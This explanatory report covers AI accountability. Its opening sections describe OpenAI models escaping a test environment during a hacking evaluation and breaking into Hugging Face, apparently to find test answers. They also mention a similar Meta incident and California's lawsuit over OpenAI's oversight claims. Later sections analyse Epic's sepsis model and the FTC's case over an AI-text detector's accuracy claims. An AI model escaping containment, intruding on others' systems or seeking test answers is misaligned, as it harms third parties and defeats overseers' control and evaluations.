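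SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, when the models escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test answers. KQED reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. Companies send the reports they do have to file to the state's emergency office, not to the public.

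At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls. KQED warned that other companies might have had similar incidents without disclosing them, and within weeks CNN reported that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Counting published incidents is therefore a poor way to compare companies' safety, because it makes companies that disclose more look more dangerous.

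### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, relying partly on the company's public safety statements. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an accusation of deceptive safety claims. The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws as the legal grounds.

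According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that its models couldn't break out of. The state alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. No court has yet tested these accusations. But by its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

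The state also argues that the testing itself endangered the public, and it could win on that claim even if OpenAI had worded every assurance carefully. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it is working on the problem and that every major AI laboratory faces it. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being singled out, but this response doesn't answer the charge that its assurances were misleading.

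The suit may also produce evidence that no framework or reporting law has produced. OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company otherwise answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over its monitoring records, which would show whether anyone was watching the agents when they escaped.

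## Vendors' accuracy claims: a sepsis alarm and an AI-text detector

The assurances in California's suit against OpenAI were broad statements about safety, but vendors of everyday AI products often advertise specific accuracy figures. The laws on the most capable models don't cover these products. A hospital tested one such figure against its own patients' records, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, demanded the evidence behind another.

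### An alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would be valuable. More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to give that warning. It regularly calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

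By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model. Epic gave accuracy figures in documents for customers, but Healthcare Innovation reports that no outsider had checked them. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee on machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, decided to test how well the model worked there.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an external validation, a test on patients from places whose data the developer did not use. The study compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

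It therefore caught 843 cases, or one for every eight patients flagged. (Healthcare Innovation gave the figure as 15 when the study came out, but 6,971 divided by 843 is 8.3.) The one-in-eight figure applies only if staff check each patient once. If they responded to every high score to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would do 109 checks per case.

Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so even the 843 overstates the benefit. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alarm could have helped. Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses said there were too many during the first wave of COVID-19, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

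### What the AUC measures

Epic's figure and Michigan's were both AUCs ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Fierce Healthcare reports a range of 0.76 to 0.83, based on Epic's documents and other data. Michigan measured 0.63.

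Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 2, 5 and 6. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of them (8 is higher than all three scores, and 4 is higher only than 2), so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

When a condition is rare, the AUC is a better measure than accuracy, the share of correct answers. A program that never raised an alarm would have been right for about 93% of Michigan's hospital stays, while Epic's model was right for about 80%.

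But a model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 18 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 4% of the others. It will flag about 11 sick patients and 39 well ones, so nearly four alarms in five are false. A newer version of Epic's model got roughly these results at a Cleveland hospital, where its AUC was 0.92.

A high AUC can also come from predictions that arrive too late. Doctors often suspect sepsis and start ordering tests before a patient meets the formal definition, and the first Epic model counted antibiotics among its inputs. Its score could therefore go up because a doctor had already acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan by removing the late predictions:

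| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A vendor could truthfully report the 0.87 even though the model was no better than guessing when a warning would have been most useful. The last row is a harsh test because the model has less data early in a stay. It also doesn't show whether the alarm helped patients whose doctors were slow to act.

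### Epic's reply

Epic said that the 2021 study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's alert threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms.

The point about the setting is true but doesn't explain the model's poor results. Michigan sent alerts at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the model missed 67% of cases. A higher setting would have missed more, and the AUC doesn't depend on the setting. The point about tuning is stronger, since hospitals' patients differ. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation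 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across the published validations. The top of that range matches the top of Epic's own, so some hospitals may have got the accuracy Epic promised.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, correctly noting that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula. But patients couldn't see it, and a formula alone doesn't show how often the model is right.

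Most of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when clinicians intervened. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh's team didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but considered billing codes too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. A model trained on Epic's definition learns to spot sepsis that clinicians have already recognised, but clinicians need help with the cases they miss.

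The definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's score. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's newer model against three common definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same patients. The definition with the highest AUC also had the fewest cases, and only about 7% of the alarms were correct under that definition. A vendor who chose the definition after seeing these results could raise the advertised AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 without changing the product.

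### The second version

Epic released the newer model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. They set the alert level at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

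| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Sepsis cases with no reliable score beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the researchers' results were consistent with the vendor's figure. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems, and the new one beat it at all four on every measure. The researchers got Epic's figure from a video call with two of its staff.

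The new model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The alarm caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it could have warned staff of at most about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

These AUCs may also be slightly too high. The hospitals had turned the alerts on, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on whether staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the alerts were turned on, which suggests the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing staff the scores.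 Under the same definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits, but only 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

Neither study measured whether the alarms save lives. In 2021 Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health, in South Carolina, in which its system was associated with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients. The association could have other causes, such as better care in general over the same period.

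Independent tests were slow to change what hospitals used. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### A detector with 98% accuracy

The second vendor, Workado, was a small Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. It sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. Subscribers paid $49 a month. Workado said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

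According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't trained the model behind its AI-text detector. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, and it was free to download. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had posted their test results online. The 98.3% was a real result, but only for academic text. On a mixture of human and AI writing from other sources, the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado never tested it on the marketing copy its customers were submitting.

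The FTC was a little careless with the same numbers when it announced that the tool's accuracy on general text was 53% and that it "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2% figure is the share of AI-written texts the tool caught, and its overall accuracy was up to 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. It would then wrongly accuse about 4 of 100 honest students, whereas a coin toss would accuse 50. That is still bad for those four students, and the tool's accuracy was far below what Workado advertised.

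### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's case rested on the substantiation rule, which requires an advertiser to have reliable evidence for a factual claim when making it. The FTC can win by proving either that a claim is false or that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence at the time. If a vendor advertises 95% accuracy in January, then first tests the product in June and measures 96%, it still broke the rule in January. Like preregistration, the rule depends on the order of events, but it requires the evidence to come before the claim.

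Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, has these main terms:

- Workado may not make any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", meaning tests that qualified people have run objectively with methods their profession accepts. It needs that evidence every time it repeats the claim.
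- It must keep the test protocols and data, records of how it kept training data out of the tests, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected use.
- It must email its subscribers about the settlement.
- It must report on its compliance after a year and then annually for three more years. The order itself lasts 20 years.

The expected-use requirement directly addresses what went wrong. The training data requirement goes further than anything the largest developers do voluntarily, since none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with test questions. But Workado has to show its records only to the FTC.

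The order includes no fine, though a later breach could cost Workado up to $53,088 per violation. A vendor in Workado's position therefore risks little with its first unsupported claim. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The second group also wanted Workado to publish its detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order was already sufficient.

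The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still mention one by name. The FTC says it made no changes after the public comments, so the analysis probably described an earlier draft. The omission is a pity, because a public statement would have let customers see that the test data were academic abstracts.

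The standard of evidence for AI products is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) expects vendors will need information about both training and testing.

### Which orders still stand

The FTC can set aside its own orders after its leadership changes. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. One was Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, including a customer review generator. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, finding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy notes that this was the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review all its final orders.

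The Workado order still stands. It is probably safer than Rytr's was, because the FTC objected to what customers might do with Rytr's tool, while Workado made a specific claim about its own product that it couldn't support. The FTC's present leadership also approved the Workado order 3–0, a month after the Action Plan appeared. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit counts more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and thinks little should be considered safe.

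### Who can check, and who can't

Michigan could test Epic's model without Epic's help because the hospital's records showed both the model's scores and what happened to the patients. A buyer with such records can check a product's accuracy without knowing how it works. The FTC had no outcome data of its own, but it could investigate the evidence Workado had relied on, which no customer could force the company to reveal.

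Both routes were slow. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released its model. Workado offered its detector online from at least November 2022, at first only as a limited free version. The FTC announced its case in April 2025, ten months after the advertisements stopped. Also, a regulator can pursue only a few vendors, and an order binds only the company it names. A hospital's study covers only its own patients, though other hospitals can learn from it.

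Some products are much easier to check than a sepsis alarm. In an afternoon, a marketing firm could have collected 50 texts of the kind it normally handles, half written by its own staff and half by an AI, and run them through Workado's detector. If the detector were 98.3% accurate, it would make five or more mistakes in only about one in 500 such tests. At 74.5% accuracy, it would make about 13 mistakes, enough to discredit the claim.

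Small hospitals are less able to check a vendor's claims because they may have the records but nobody to analyse them. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them, and the editorial published with the 2021 study urged hospitals to employ data scientists to do this work. Because each hospital can now train its own copy of the new model, a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

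The people these products are used on can do even less to check the vendors' claims. A patient doesn't know the sepsis score exists. A student accused of cheating, or a journalist whose article is rejected, because of a detector's result hasn't bought the product, has no past results to test it on and can't demand the vendor's evidence. They all depend on the hospital, school or publisher to have checked.

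### What a contract could require

Buyers have the most leverage before they sign. A few clauses would have prevented much of the trouble in these two cases:

| Contract term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A silent trial on the buyer's own data before launch | Michigan published its test of the alarm more than a year after pausing the alerts |
| The exact test behind the advertised figure, including the data and the definition of a correct answer | Epic used billing codes, and Workado relied on tests of academic abstracts |
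| Access to stored scores for the buyer and for researchers it chooses | Small hospitals could share an analyst or use a university's |
| The right to publish the results, whatever they are | Other buyers could learn from a bad result without repeating the test |
| Notice of any change to the model, with time to test it again | A result for the first version of Epic's model says little about the second |
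| The right to cancel without penalty if the product misses an agreed figure | A vendor would lose money by exaggerating |

The right to publish is the term that most helps people outside the contract. Without it, a hundred hospitals could each discover the same flaw and keep it to themselves, while the vendor advertised the few good results. Vendors may reasonably ask to see a study before publication so they can correct errors, but if they could veto it, the published studies would be another case of selective reporting. The 2021 study described existing practice as an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

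A customer paying $49 a month can't insist on such terms the way a large hospital group can. Small buyers could negotiate together, or refuse products whose terms of service forbid testing. Schools and hospitals could also tell students and patients how often the tool is wrong for people like them, and let them challenge a result.
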